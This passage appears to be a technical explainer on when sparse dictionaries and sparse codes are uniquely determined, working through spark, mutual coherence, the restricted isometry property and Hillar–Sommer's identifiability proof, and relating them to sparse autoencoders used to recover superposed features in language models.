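# Uniqueness of sparse dictionaries and the recovery of superposed features

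## Features, dictionaries and sparse codes

Sparse dictionary learning is the task of writing each of many data vectors as a weighted sum of a few directions, when neither the directions nor the weights are known beforehand. It developed in neuroscience and signal processing, alongside compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse vector (one with few nonzero entries) from fewer measurements than it has entries. Since 2023, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have relied on it heavily. They train a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split a large model's internal states into directions, and then label those directions, for example as "legal terms" or "apostrophes". Labelling makes most sense if there is one right set of directions to find. Theorems give conditions under which there is only one such set, up to harmless relabelling, but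 how far real networks meet those conditions is an open question.

### Activations, features and superposition

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of d numbers, called the layer's activation vector, y. A language model produces one such vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small Pythia models, where d is 512 in one and 1,024 in the other.

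Reading y one entry at a time is the obvious approach, but it mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In some layers, the choice of coordinates that defines the entries is itself arbitrary. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can multiply a model's word embeddings by a random invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that follow, which changes the entries but not what the model computes.

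So people look for directions instead. Here, a feature is a variable that the network is assumed to represent, such as whether the text is in French, even if no method has found it. (Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively chose properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.) Treating a feature as a direction means assuming that it has a fixed vector a in the d-dimensional space, and that it contributes x times a to the activation when its value is x. When several features are active, their contributions add up.

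Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether a vision network's activations for separate concepts add up. They summed its activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the result was close to the activations for a picture of both. Ten further examples gave similar results, but sums of raw pixels did not. The test was small and used large, obvious concepts.

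A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, so a 512-dimensional space has 512. A language model plausibly represents far more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is geometrically possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into d dimensions grows exponentially with d. The overlap causes interference, since an active feature looks like slight activity in the features whose directions overlap with its own. Sparsity limits the interference because most features are off most of the time.

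Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two independent features share one dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and y = x₁ − x₂. The positive part of y serves as the estimate of x₁, and the negative part as the estimate of x₂. This readout is wrong only when both features are on, which has probability p². At p = 0.05 it recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers half, however small p is.

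Recovery can fail in their next case, which has three unit-length directions in a plane, 120° apart. If one feature is on, a similar readout recovers it exactly. If all three are equally on, the directions cancel and y is zero, just as when nothing is on, so no decoder can distinguish the two situations.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions, and the networks learned arrangements like these. With dense features, a network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. With features that were zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. They say it is unclear how much of this generalises to real networks. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that features are superposed either. Shi and colleagues take two perpendicular features, each on its own neuron, and rotate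 the pair by 45°. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features are still perpendicular.

### The model y = Ax and its rivals

Collect the m feature directions as the columns of a matrix A with d rows. A is the dictionary and each column is an atom. Collect the feature values in a vector x of length m, the code. Then

y = Ax.

Under superposition, m is greater than d, so the dictionary is overcomplete. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero, and its support is the set of positions of the nonzero entries. The observer has N activations and knows neither A nor the codes. Real activations fit the equation only roughly, so versions used in practice add a constant offset and an error term.

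Without a sparsity requirement, the equation hardly constrains the dictionary. For any invertible m × m matrix M, (AM)(M⁻¹x) = Ax, so the dictionary AM with codes M⁻¹x reproduces every activation as well as the original pair. *Unique sparse decomposition of low rank matrices* (2021) starts from the same fact, that the factorisation is not unique without further assumptions.

To Elhage and colleagues, for example, "cat" and "car" seem like two features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem like mixtures. If the cat atom is (1, 0) and the car atom is (0.6, 0.8), the mixed dictionary has atoms (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8), and the matrix M has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

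| The text mentions | Activation y | Code in cat, car | Code in cat + car, cat − car |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| a car | (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |
| both | (3.2, 1.6) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

Both dictionaries reproduce all three activations perfectly, so we can't tell from the algebra which one is the mixture. Pairwise correlations don't help much either. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (2024), which concerns the related problem of independent component analysis, notes that replacing A with AU, for any orthogonal matrix U (a rotation or reflection), doesn't change the covariance of the data.

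Sparsity can distinguish separate cat and car atoms from mixtures of the two, depending on the data. If most texts mention a cat or a car and few mention both, the separate atoms need one nonzero weight for most texts where the mixtures need two, so a search for sparse codes selects the separate atoms. But if cats and cars always appeared together in equal measure, the sparsest dictionary would contain the atom "cat + car", and the method would return it even if people think of it as a mixture.

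### Order and scale

Some rivals survive any demand for sparsity. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders entries, and D a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which rescales them. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, write the identity

Ax = (AD⁻¹Pᵀ)(PDx).

The code PDx has exactly as many nonzero entries as x, so counting nonzeros can't distinguish them, and more data of the same kind won't help. In the example, one could list the car first and make its atom three times as long with weights a third the size. Every uniqueness theorem in the field therefore promises uniqueness only up to permutation and scaling. Hillar and Sommer also prove that, for k smaller than m, matrices of the form PD are the only invertible matrices that turn every k-sparse code into a k-sparse code. This doesn't establish uniqueness,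 because in an overcomplete dictionary some combinations of atoms sum to zero. A rival solution's codes can differ by a different one of these combinations for each sample, so they need not come from the old codes through a single matrix M.

Conventions can reduce the remaining ambiguity. If every atom must have length 1, an atom can still change sign along with its weight. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) accordingly treats recovery as being up to order and sign, which for three atoms leaves 48 equivalent dictionaries. If the weights must also be nonnegative, the signs are fixed and only the six orderings remain. Requiring unit length only fixes a scale, but requiring nonnegative weights is a real assumption about the features, because a variable that takes both positive and negative values then needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions.

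### History: from image patches to language models

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field modelled image patches of 16 × 16 pixels as weighted sums of 192 learned patterns. Their cost function added the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on spreading activity over many weights. For each patch they solved for the best weights, then adjusted the patterns slightly to lower the average cost, over about 400,000 presentations. The learned patterns were localised, oriented edges, similar to the preferred stimuli of cells in the visual cortex. Olshausen and Field also built artificial images from known sparse components and checked that the method found them, a test that is impossible with real data. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, considered the case of more patterns than effective dimensions.

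Researchers extended sparse coding from images to language in several stages. Klindt and colleagues list work on word vectors, the fixed vectors that older language systems assigned to words. In one 2015 study, people picked out the odd word in a group 57% of the time when the groups came from the raw vectors and 71% when they came from sparse codes. By 2021, others had applied sparse coding to the layers of BERT, an early transformer language model. In the autumn of 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues, both prompted by the superposition hypothesis, published their autoencoder results within weeks of each other.

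### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the patch-by-patch search of Olshausen and Field with a single pass. In its common form it computes

x̂ = ReLU(E(y − b) + c)

ŷ = Âx̂ + b,

where the hats mark learned estimates. The encoder E is an m × d matrix that takes an activation to m numbers, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder Â is the learned dictionary. One latent is one unit of the SAE: an entry of x̂ together with its atom in Â. Training adjusts everything at once to lower the loss

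‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖x̂‖₁,

averaged over the N activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the latents and multiplies the sum by a constant λ that the researcher picks. This L1 penalty stands in for a count of nonzero entries, which gradient descent cannot handle.

Making every atom ten times longer and every latent ten times smaller leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the penalty tenfold. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues, like Bricken and colleagues, hold the atoms at unit length. The penalty also biases the latents downward. With a single unit atom and a true weight of 2, the loss is (2 − x̂)² + λx̂, which is smallest at x̂ = 2 − λ/2, below the true weight.

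Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoid the shrinkage with a TopK SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Its encoder keeps the k largest latents for each input and zeroes the others, so the researcher sets the sparsity directly and the loss contains only the reconstruction term. They trained one with 16 million latents on activations of GPT-4. Bricken and colleagues had concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, though they trained others with between 512 and 131,072 latents. In every case, the researchers chose the width m rather than deriving it from the network.

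A low loss does not guarantee good atoms either. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly if its atoms densely filled the space, but such a dictionary would be "completely structure-less".

### Four questions about a decomposition

Claims that an SAE has found "the" features of a model tend to run several questions together.

Code uniqueness is the question of whether an activation has only one k-sparse code when the true dictionary is known. With the three directions at 120°, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give the same y. Limiting codes to one nonzero entry leaves only (1, 0, 0), but a limit of two also allows (0, −1, −1) if weights can be negative. This is a question in compressed sensing, where the basic requirement is the spark condition: no two different k-sparse codes give the same vector.

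Dictionary uniqueness is harder because A is now unknown too. Hillar and Sommer say that a dataset has a unique sparse coding when any other k-sparse coding of it is the same up to order and scale. This property depends only on the data, not on any algorithm. If no sample uses an atom, that atom can't be recovered from the data.

Even when the data admit only one dictionary, gradient descent may settle on a different one. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) therefore ask first when the problem is well posed, and then whether it can be solved efficiently. The word "identifiable" is also used in two senses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an SAE is identifiable if training recovers the true dictionary and codes, up to symmetries such as order and scale. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead requires independent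 trainings to agree with one another, up to order and sign. This agreement is called seed stability when only the random seed differs. Researchers can measure it on real models, but a procedure that found the same wrong dictionary every time would also meet the requirement.

No uniqueness theorem shows whether the network uses the directions at all. Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful enough dictionary learner might extract features that the model cannot access, and they preferred SAEs partly because an SAE's encoder resembles a layer of the model. Testing whether the model uses a direction requires an intervention. Cunningham and colleagues gave a model a sentence in which one person hands something to another, copied in latent values from a version with a different recipient, and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards the new name. They needed to edit fewer SAE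 directions than principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to get the same effect.

That is good evidence that the directions matter to the output, but weaker evidence that they are the only right ones. If a model uses "cat" and "car" separately, pushing its activation along "cat + car" will also change its predictions, so the mixed atom will look causally important.

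## When a sparse code is the only one for a known dictionary

Suppose a researcher knows the true dictionary A and wants to find the code x behind one activation y. When m is greater than d, the equation y = Ax has infinitely many solutions, so the researcher must use sparsity to pick one. Whether there is only one sparse solution depends on which sets of atoms are linearly dependent. Finding that solution in noisy data also depends on which sets are nearly dependent.

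### The spark theorem

A set of atoms is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. The spark of A is the size of its smallest dependent set. The basic theorem is that every vector has at most one k-sparse code if and only if the spark is greater than 2k.

To prove it, suppose that x and x′ are both k-sparse and that Ax = Ax′. Then A(x − x′) = 0. The difference x − x′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, because each of them comes from x or from x′. If any entry were nonzero, the difference would give a dependency among at most 2k atoms, which a spark above 2k rules out. So x = x′. In the other direction, suppose that 2k or fewer atoms are dependent. Then some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation, with their signs reversed, gives two different k-sparse codes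 for the same vector.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, trace the theorem to Gorodnitsky and Rao (1997) and to Donoho and Elad (2003), who coined the word "spark". They point out the surprising consequence that anyone who has a code with fewer than spark/2 nonzero entries knows it is the sparsest, even if they guessed it. Finding the sparsest code is a search over combinations, and in most such searches one can only check that small changes bring no improvement.

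A small example shows how the condition fails. Take the four coordinate vectors e₁ to e₄ in four dimensions and join to them the Hadamard basis:

h₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), h₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), h₃ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), h₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1).

Each basis consists of four perpendicular unit vectors, so the dictionary has eight atoms in four dimensions. But

e₁ + e₃ = (1, 0, 1, 0) = h₁ + h₂.

One vector has two 2-sparse codes that share no atoms. If e₁ stood for "French", e₃ for "legal", h₁ for "question" and h₂ for "verse", a French legal text would produce the same activation as a question in verse, and no decoder could tell them apart.

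The spark of this dictionary is 4. The four atoms above are linearly dependent, but no three atoms are, because a combination of two coordinate vectors has at most two nonzero entries while every h has four, and a combination of two h's never has exactly one nonzero entry. So every 1-sparse code is unique, but some 2-sparse codes are not. *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases* (Elad and Bruckstein, 2002) gives an elementary proof of the general uncertainty principle, which limits how sparse a vector can be in two different bases at once. For this pair of bases, a nonzero vector's two representations must have at least 4 nonzero entries in total.

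All the weights in the example are positive, so an SAE's nonnegative latents would not prevent the collision. Nonnegativity does help in other cases, because two nonnegative k-sparse codes can collide only if some dependency has at most k positive and at most k negative weights. The three directions at 120° have a single dependency, whose three weights all have the same sign, so nonnegative codes with two active features are unique even though the spark is 3. The Hadamard dependency has two positive and two negative weights, so nonnegative codes with two active features can still collide.

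### Why the spark condition is too easy to meet

A matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has spark d + 1 with probability 1. A set of d columns is dependent only if its determinant is zero, which has probability zero, and there are finitely many such sets. The spark can't be larger, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent. Almost every dictionary therefore has unique k-sparse codes for every k up to d/2, and no overcomplete dictionary has them for larger k.

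The condition does not depend on the number of atoms, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. A billion random atoms in ten dimensions meet it at k = 5, although many of them point in almost the same direction.

For a particular dictionary that isn't random, someone would have to check that every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, which is infeasible at realistic sizes. With 4,096 atoms and k = 10, there are about 7 × 10⁵³ such sets. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and Bruckstein and colleagues note that computing the spark is at least as hard.

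On the other hand, showing that a dictionary fails can be easy, because one small dependent set of atoms is enough. In *Can We Allow Linear Dependencies in the Dictionary*, Giryes and Elad (2013) built a dictionary of 2,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions and made half of the atoms linear combinations of three others, which held the spark to 4. They tried to recover sparse signals from random measurements. The algorithm almost always returned the wrong code but in most cases returned the right signal Ax, so a good reconstruction is poor evidence that the code is correct.

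The more serious weakness of the spark condition is that it ignores noise. Two unit atoms in a plane, 0.01 radians apart, have spark 3, so 1-sparse codes are unique. But the point halfway between their tips is only about 0.005 from each, so noise of that size can cause one feature to be mistaken for the other.

Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010), in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*, bounded the error that noise can cause in the recovered code. Let σ be the smallest length that A gives to any unit-length code with at most 2k nonzero entries. If the noise has length at most ε, the sparsest code that reproduces y to within ε has an error of at most 2ε/σ. For the two close atoms, σ is about 0.0071, so ε = 0.005 gives a bound of 1.41, which is the distance between the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten correctly conclude that all codes within the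 spark limit are stable, since a spark above 2k makes σ positive, but σ can still be tiny. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, had stated more cautiously that finding sparse representations is unstable in general, and that stability requires favourable structure in the dictionary as well as sparsity.

### Mutual coherence

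The simplest such structure concerns pairs of atoms. The mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. Anyone can compute it by comparing all pairs, even for a trained SAE. If

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then k-sparse codes are unique. Tropp (2010), in *The Sparsity Gap*, attributes the result to Donoho and Huo for two joined orthonormal bases and to Gribonval and Nielsen for every dictionary.

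The condition follows from the spark theorem. Suppose n unit-length atoms are linearly dependent, so that their sum with weights c₁, …, cₙ, not all zero, is zero. Let cᵢ be the largest weight in absolute value. The inner product of the sum with atom aᵢ is also zero, so the other n − 1 terms must cancel cᵢ. Each of those terms is at most μ|cᵢ| in absolute value, so 1 ≤ (n − 1)μ. Every dependent set therefore has at least 1 + 1/μ atoms, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. In the Hadamard example, μ is ½ and the condition allows only k = 1, which is the right answer.

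Donoho and colleagues proved that under the same condition, noise causes an error of at most 2ε/√(1 − μ(2k − 1)) in the code.

Unfortunately, coherence cannot be very small in an overcomplete dictionary. The Welch bound gives the limit:

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

Shi and colleagues derive the bound from the matrix G = AᵀA, which holds the inner products of all pairs of atoms. For unit-length atoms, the diagonal entries of G are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most d of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/d. This sum equals the sum of the squared entries of G. Subtracting m for the diagonal and dividing by the m(m − 1) remaining entries shows that the average squared overlap is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The largest squared overlap is at least as big as this average. Dictionaries that reach the bound have equal overlaps between all pairs, like the three directions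 at 120°.

When m is at least 2d, the lower bound on μ is about 1/√(2d) or more, so the coherence condition can guarantee uniqueness only for k up to order √d. For a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, μ is at least 0.0156, so the condition covers at most 32 active features, while the spark limit is 2,048. For 1,000 atoms in 500 dimensions, Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten give limits of 250 active features by spark and 11 by coherence.

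No proof that uses coherence alone can close this gap. Tropp's counterexample is the Dirac comb, a row of √d evenly spaced spikes, which is also a sum of √d sine waves. The Hadamard collision is the same effect at d = 4, with two atoms from each basis. A stronger result requires more assumptions about the dictionary or the codes.

### The restricted isometry property and basis pursuit

The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at whole groups of atoms. A dictionary has RIP of order s with constant δₛ if

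(1 − δₛ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖x‖²

for every s-sparse code x, where ‖x‖ is ordinary length. Set s = 2k. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, then A sends no nonzero 2k-sparse code to zero, so the spark is greater than 2k. The constant also measures the margin. Giryes and Elad give the argument: the true code and the estimated one each reproduce y to within ε, so A gives their difference a length of at most 2ε, and because the difference is 2k-sparse, its own length is at most 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ). For the two atoms 0.01 radians apart, δ₂ is 0.99995, and the guarantee is correspondingly poor.

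Random dictionaries have this property with high probability once d is of order k log(m/k). On any given set of 2k atoms, a random matrix distorts lengths badly with a probability that falls exponentially with d. The number of such sets is roughly (m/k) raised to the power 2k, up to a constant factor inside the bracket, and d must grow like the logarithm of that number to keep the total probability of failure small. So k can be nearly proportional to d, a large improvement on √d. As with spark, however, nobody can check the property directly on a large dictionary.

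RIP also makes the code computable. Basis pursuit minimises the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, ‖x‖₁, subject to Ax = y, instead of minimising the number of nonzero entries. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The L1 penalty in an SAE's loss is the same substitute for counting. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites Candès's classical result that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code, with an error proportional to the noise, if δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, about 0.414. Basis pursuit also succeeds whenever k satisfies the coherence condition.

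Basis pursuit can fail even when the sparse code is unique. In the Hadamard dictionary, the vector (2, 0, 1, 0) has only one 2-sparse code, 2e₁ + e₃, because if a combination of two h's has only two nonzero entries, those entries are equal in size. The vector also equals e₁ + h₁ + h₂. The absolute weights add up to 3 in both codes, so the linear program does not favor the sparser one.

A k-sparse code is unique if every dependency has more than 2k nonzero weights, however small some of them are. Basis pursuit finds every k-sparse code if and only if, in every dependency, the k largest weights in absolute value make up less than half of the total absolute weight. In e₁ + e₃ − h₁ − h₂ = 0, two weights make up exactly half, so this condition fails for k = 2.

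### Worst cases and typical cases

These guarantees cover every k-sparse code, including the worst combination of atoms and weights. The Hadamard example suggests that this may be too pessimistic. The vectors built from e₁ and e₃ form one plane, and those built from h₁ and h₂ form another. The planes meet only in a line, so a code on e₁ and e₃ can give the same vector as a code on h₁ and h₂ only if the weights on e₁ and e₃ are equal.

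Tropp turned this observation into a theorem. He considers dictionaries whose atoms cover the space evenly and whose coherence is at most a constant over log m, a mild requirement. Suppose k atoms are chosen at random, with k up to order d/log m, and their weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. Then, for all but a fraction of order 1/m of the supports, the resulting code is the unique sparsest one with probability 1.

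He also shows that other codes for the same signal tend to use many more atoms. If k linearly independent atoms have weights drawn from a continuous distribution, any code that avoids all of those atoms needs more than √k/μ − k atoms. With μ = 1/64 and k = 100, that is more than 540 atoms. The worst-case bound, 1/μ − k, is negative here, so it rules out no codes.

The argument needs continuous weights, which are a doubtful assumption for features that are either on or off. If both weights equal 1, the code on e₁ and e₃ is the one that collides. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) treats on/off features directly. Its readout takes the inner product of y with each atom, adds an offset and applies a ReLU. It succeeds if the outputs are positive for exactly the active features.

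With k active features, each output includes interference from up to k overlaps, each about 1/√d in size. In the worst case, the overlaps all have the same sign and add up to k/√d. This sum has to stay below about ½, so k can be at most of order √d. If the active features are a random set, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and the sum is closer to √(k/d). Then k can be as large as order d/log m, where dividing by log m is necessary to get all m features right at once.

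At realistic sizes, the constants in the typical-case guarantee can cancel its advantage over the worst-case one. For about a million evenly spread atoms in 4,096 dimensions with coherence 1/64, the typical-case theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantees success 99% of the time with about 16 active features on average, whereas the worst-case guarantee for the same readout covers 32. With their constants and a million features, the typical-case guarantee covers more active features than the worst-case one only above roughly 10,000 dimensions. The readout may handle more active features than either theorem guarantees.

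One can check their worst-case criterion by adding, for each atom, its k largest positive overlaps with other atoms and the absolute values of its k − 1 largest negative ones. If the total is less than the atom's squared length for every atom, the readout works for every set of k on/off features. In the Hadamard dictionary, e₁ overlaps by ½ with each h, so its total at k = 2 is 1. This equals its squared length, so the criterion fails, as it should.

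Random supports are also an assumption, and features in text do not activate independently. For example, "court" and "contract" appear together far more often than they would by chance. If their atoms both overlap with the same third atom, the interference adds up whenever both features are active, which happens often, and a theorem about random supports gives no guarantee for those inputs.

### The cost of a linear readout

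Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. Researchers often use a much simpler method, a linear probe, which estimates feature i as the inner product of y with a fixed vector bᵢ. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish two claims that people often confuse. Linear representation means that y = Ax. Linear accessibility means that linear probes can recover the features from y, and it requires more dimensions.

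A probe returns xᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ plus interference xⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ from every other active feature j. Suppose the values lie between −1 and 1 and the permitted error is ε. If the atoms serve as their own probes and all overlaps are below ε/k, the total interference stays below ε. Random atoms achieve this when d is of order k² log m/ε². For fixed k, the number of readable features can therefore still grow exponentially with d.

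The harder half of their result is that no choice of probes does much better. The inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ form an m × m matrix of rank at most d, with diagonal entries close to 1. A theorem of Alon implies that a low-rank matrix with such a diagonal cannot have uniformly tiny entries elsewhere. Garg and colleagues apply this to every sufficiently large subset of the features, so each subset contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to have this much interference from each of 2k atoms. At least k of these interference terms have the same sign, so activating those k features together produces an error above ε. The required d is therefore at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

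Adding an offset and a ReLU to the probe does not change this order, because thresholding the output of an increasing function is equivalent to thresholding its input. The ReLU encoder of an SAE has this form, so this result is relevant to its amortisation gap.

The atoms need not be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which all atoms share a large common component, so their cosine similarities are close to 1, but the probes barely respond to that component. The simplest proof of uniqueness doesn't apply when coherence is this high, but the features may still be readable.

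Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put numbers to the gap. For a million features with 100 active at once, they give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery, and observe that a typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two. Both figures come from inserting m and k into the formulas and setting the unknown constants to 1. The constants matter a great deal:

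| Readout | Has to work for | Dimensions, constants dropped | Dimensions, using a proof's constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | every 100-sparse code | 920 | more than 5,500 |
| Linear | every 100-sparse code | 20,000 | 2.2 million |
| Linear | one support fixed in advance, 99% of the time | 1,400 | 15,000 |

The figure of 5,500 follows from the RIP condition. A typical set of 200 random unit-length atoms multiplies the squared length of some code by about (1 + √(200/d))². At d = 920 that factor is 2.15, so δ₂ₖ is above 1, and it falls to the required 0.414 only when d exceeds about 5,500. The RIP condition is sufficient but not necessary, so basis pursuit may well succeed with fewer dimensions, though this theorem does not guarantee success at d = 4,096.

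The linear figures are no more certain. The 2.2 million comes from Garg and colleagues' random construction with a permitted error of ½, and a better construction might need far less. Their lower bound, which gives the 20,000, holds only when ε is above k^(3/2)·√5/√m. For these numbers that threshold is 2.2, which is more than the error of a probe that always returns zero (at most 1). Garg and colleagues consider the restriction minor because they have in mind a k of order log m, which is about 14 for a million features.

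The last row of the table comes from Vompa's result. He fixes one support, draws the dictionary at random and finds that linear readout then needs only order k log m dimensions, close to the order for basis pursuit. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, the measured failure rates approached his Gaussian estimate as failures became rare. So the quadratic growth comes from requiring one set of probes to work for every combination of features. Under that requirement, doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions linear readout needs, while it roughly doubles those needed for basis pursuit.

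## When the data determine the dictionary as well

The results so far assume that the researcher knows the dictionary. Suppose instead that the researcher uses N activations to find a dictionary B, also with m atoms, that reproduces every activation from k-sparse codes. Must B be the true dictionary A, up to permutation and scaling?

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that the data determine the dictionary A if A meets the spark condition and every possible support (every set of k atoms) has at least k + 1 samples in sufficiently general position. But their proof also assumes that any rival dictionary B meets the spark condition and that its codes cover every support, so it doesn't exclude rivals that fail either assumption. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, object to a further condition,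 that no k-dimensional space contains k + 1 samples unless k atoms of A span it. A rival dictionary would typically create a space that violates this condition, so they say the condition "basically means that uniqueness is assumed from the start".

Hillar and Sommer removed the conditions on the rival dictionary B, which can be any matrix with m columns and use any k-sparse codes. Their theorem restricts only A and the true codes. This form is more useful for SAEs, because nobody can check the spark condition on a trained dictionary with thousands of atoms.

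### One active atom per sample

The proof is short when k = 1. The spark condition then means that no atom of A is zero and no two are parallel. Suppose each atom aᵢ occurs in at least one sample yᵢ = cᵢaᵢ, with cᵢ ≠ 0.

The rival also uses one atom per sample, so yᵢ = tᵢb for some atom b of B. Call the position of that atom π(i). The weight tᵢ is not zero, because yᵢ is not zero. If two different atoms aᵢ and aⱼ had the same π, then yᵢ and yⱼ would both be multiples of the same b, and aᵢ and aⱼ would be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. So π sends the m atoms of A to m different atoms of B. Since B has only m atoms, π is a permutation, and

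aᵢ = (tᵢ/cᵢ) b_π(i) for every i.

This proves the claim that B is A with its atoms reordered and rescaled. No two atoms of B are parallel either, so each sample has only one code in B, which is the true code with the same reordering and the inverse rescaling. The proof needs just m samples, one for each atom.

### Several active atoms per sample

When k = 2, each sample lies in the plane spanned by its two atoms, so a single sample is not enough to identify either atom. The proof therefore matches planes first, then recovers the atoms from how the planes intersect. For general k, the spans of k atoms replace the planes.

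There are C(m, k) possible supports, or 560 for m = 16 and k = 3. Hillar and Sommer put k·C(m, k) samples on each support (1,680 in this example) and choose the weights so that any k of the samples on a support are linearly independent. Weights of the form (t, t², …, tᵏ), with a different nonzero t for each sample, have this property.

Now take the 1,680 samples on one triple of true atoms. The rival codes each of them with one of its own 560 triples, so at least one rival triple must receive three or more. Three such samples are linearly independent, so they span the same three-dimensional space as the true triple. They also lie in the span of the rival triple, which has at most three dimensions. The two spans are therefore equal. (1,121 samples would have been enough, since two for each of the 560 rival triples accounts for only 1,120.)

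Every span of k true atoms now has a matching span of k rival atoms. To get from spans to atoms, Hillar and Sommer use the fact that, under the spark condition, the spans of two supports intersect only in the span of their shared atoms. A vector in both spans has a k-sparse code on each support. The spark condition makes these two codes equal, so the code uses only atoms in both supports.

They work through an example with three linearly independent atoms and k = 2. Suppose the matching is

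| Plane of the true atoms | Plane of the rival atoms |
|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | b₂, b₃ |
| a₁, a₃ | b₁, b₂ |
| a₂, a₃ | b₁, b₃ |

The atom a₁ lies on the line where the planes in the top two rows meet. The rival pairs in those rows share b₂, so b₂ lies on the same line and is a multiple of a₁. Likewise, b₃ is a multiple of a₂, and b₁ is a multiple of a₃.

For larger k, the proof shrinks the matched supports one atom at a time. Different supports of A have different spans, so they match different supports of B, and since the two dictionaries have equally many supports, every support of B is matched. If two supports of B share k − 1 atoms, their spans have at least k − 1 dimensions in common, so the matching supports of A must also share k − 1 atoms, and these span the same space as the shared atoms of B. This turns a matching between sets of k atoms into one between sets of k − 1 atoms, and k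 − 1 such steps give a matching between single atoms.

Once the dictionaries agree, the codes must agree too. Rewriting the other dictionary's code in terms of A gives a k-sparse code for the same activation, and under the spark condition each activation has only one such code.

The codes can therefore be right even when the atoms look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer give an example in which they used a random matrix to compress 16 × 16 image patches to half their dimension. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the familiar oriented edges. Real image patches fit the model only approximately, so the example illustrates the theorem but does not test it.

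### How many samples are enough

The theorem requires 1,680 samples on each of 560 supports, or k·C(m, k)² = 940,800 in total, to determine a dictionary of m = 16 atoms when k = 3. Hillar and Sommer reduced this to four samples per support, or (k + 1)·C(m, k) = 2,240 in total, by drawing the weights at random from a continuous distribution.

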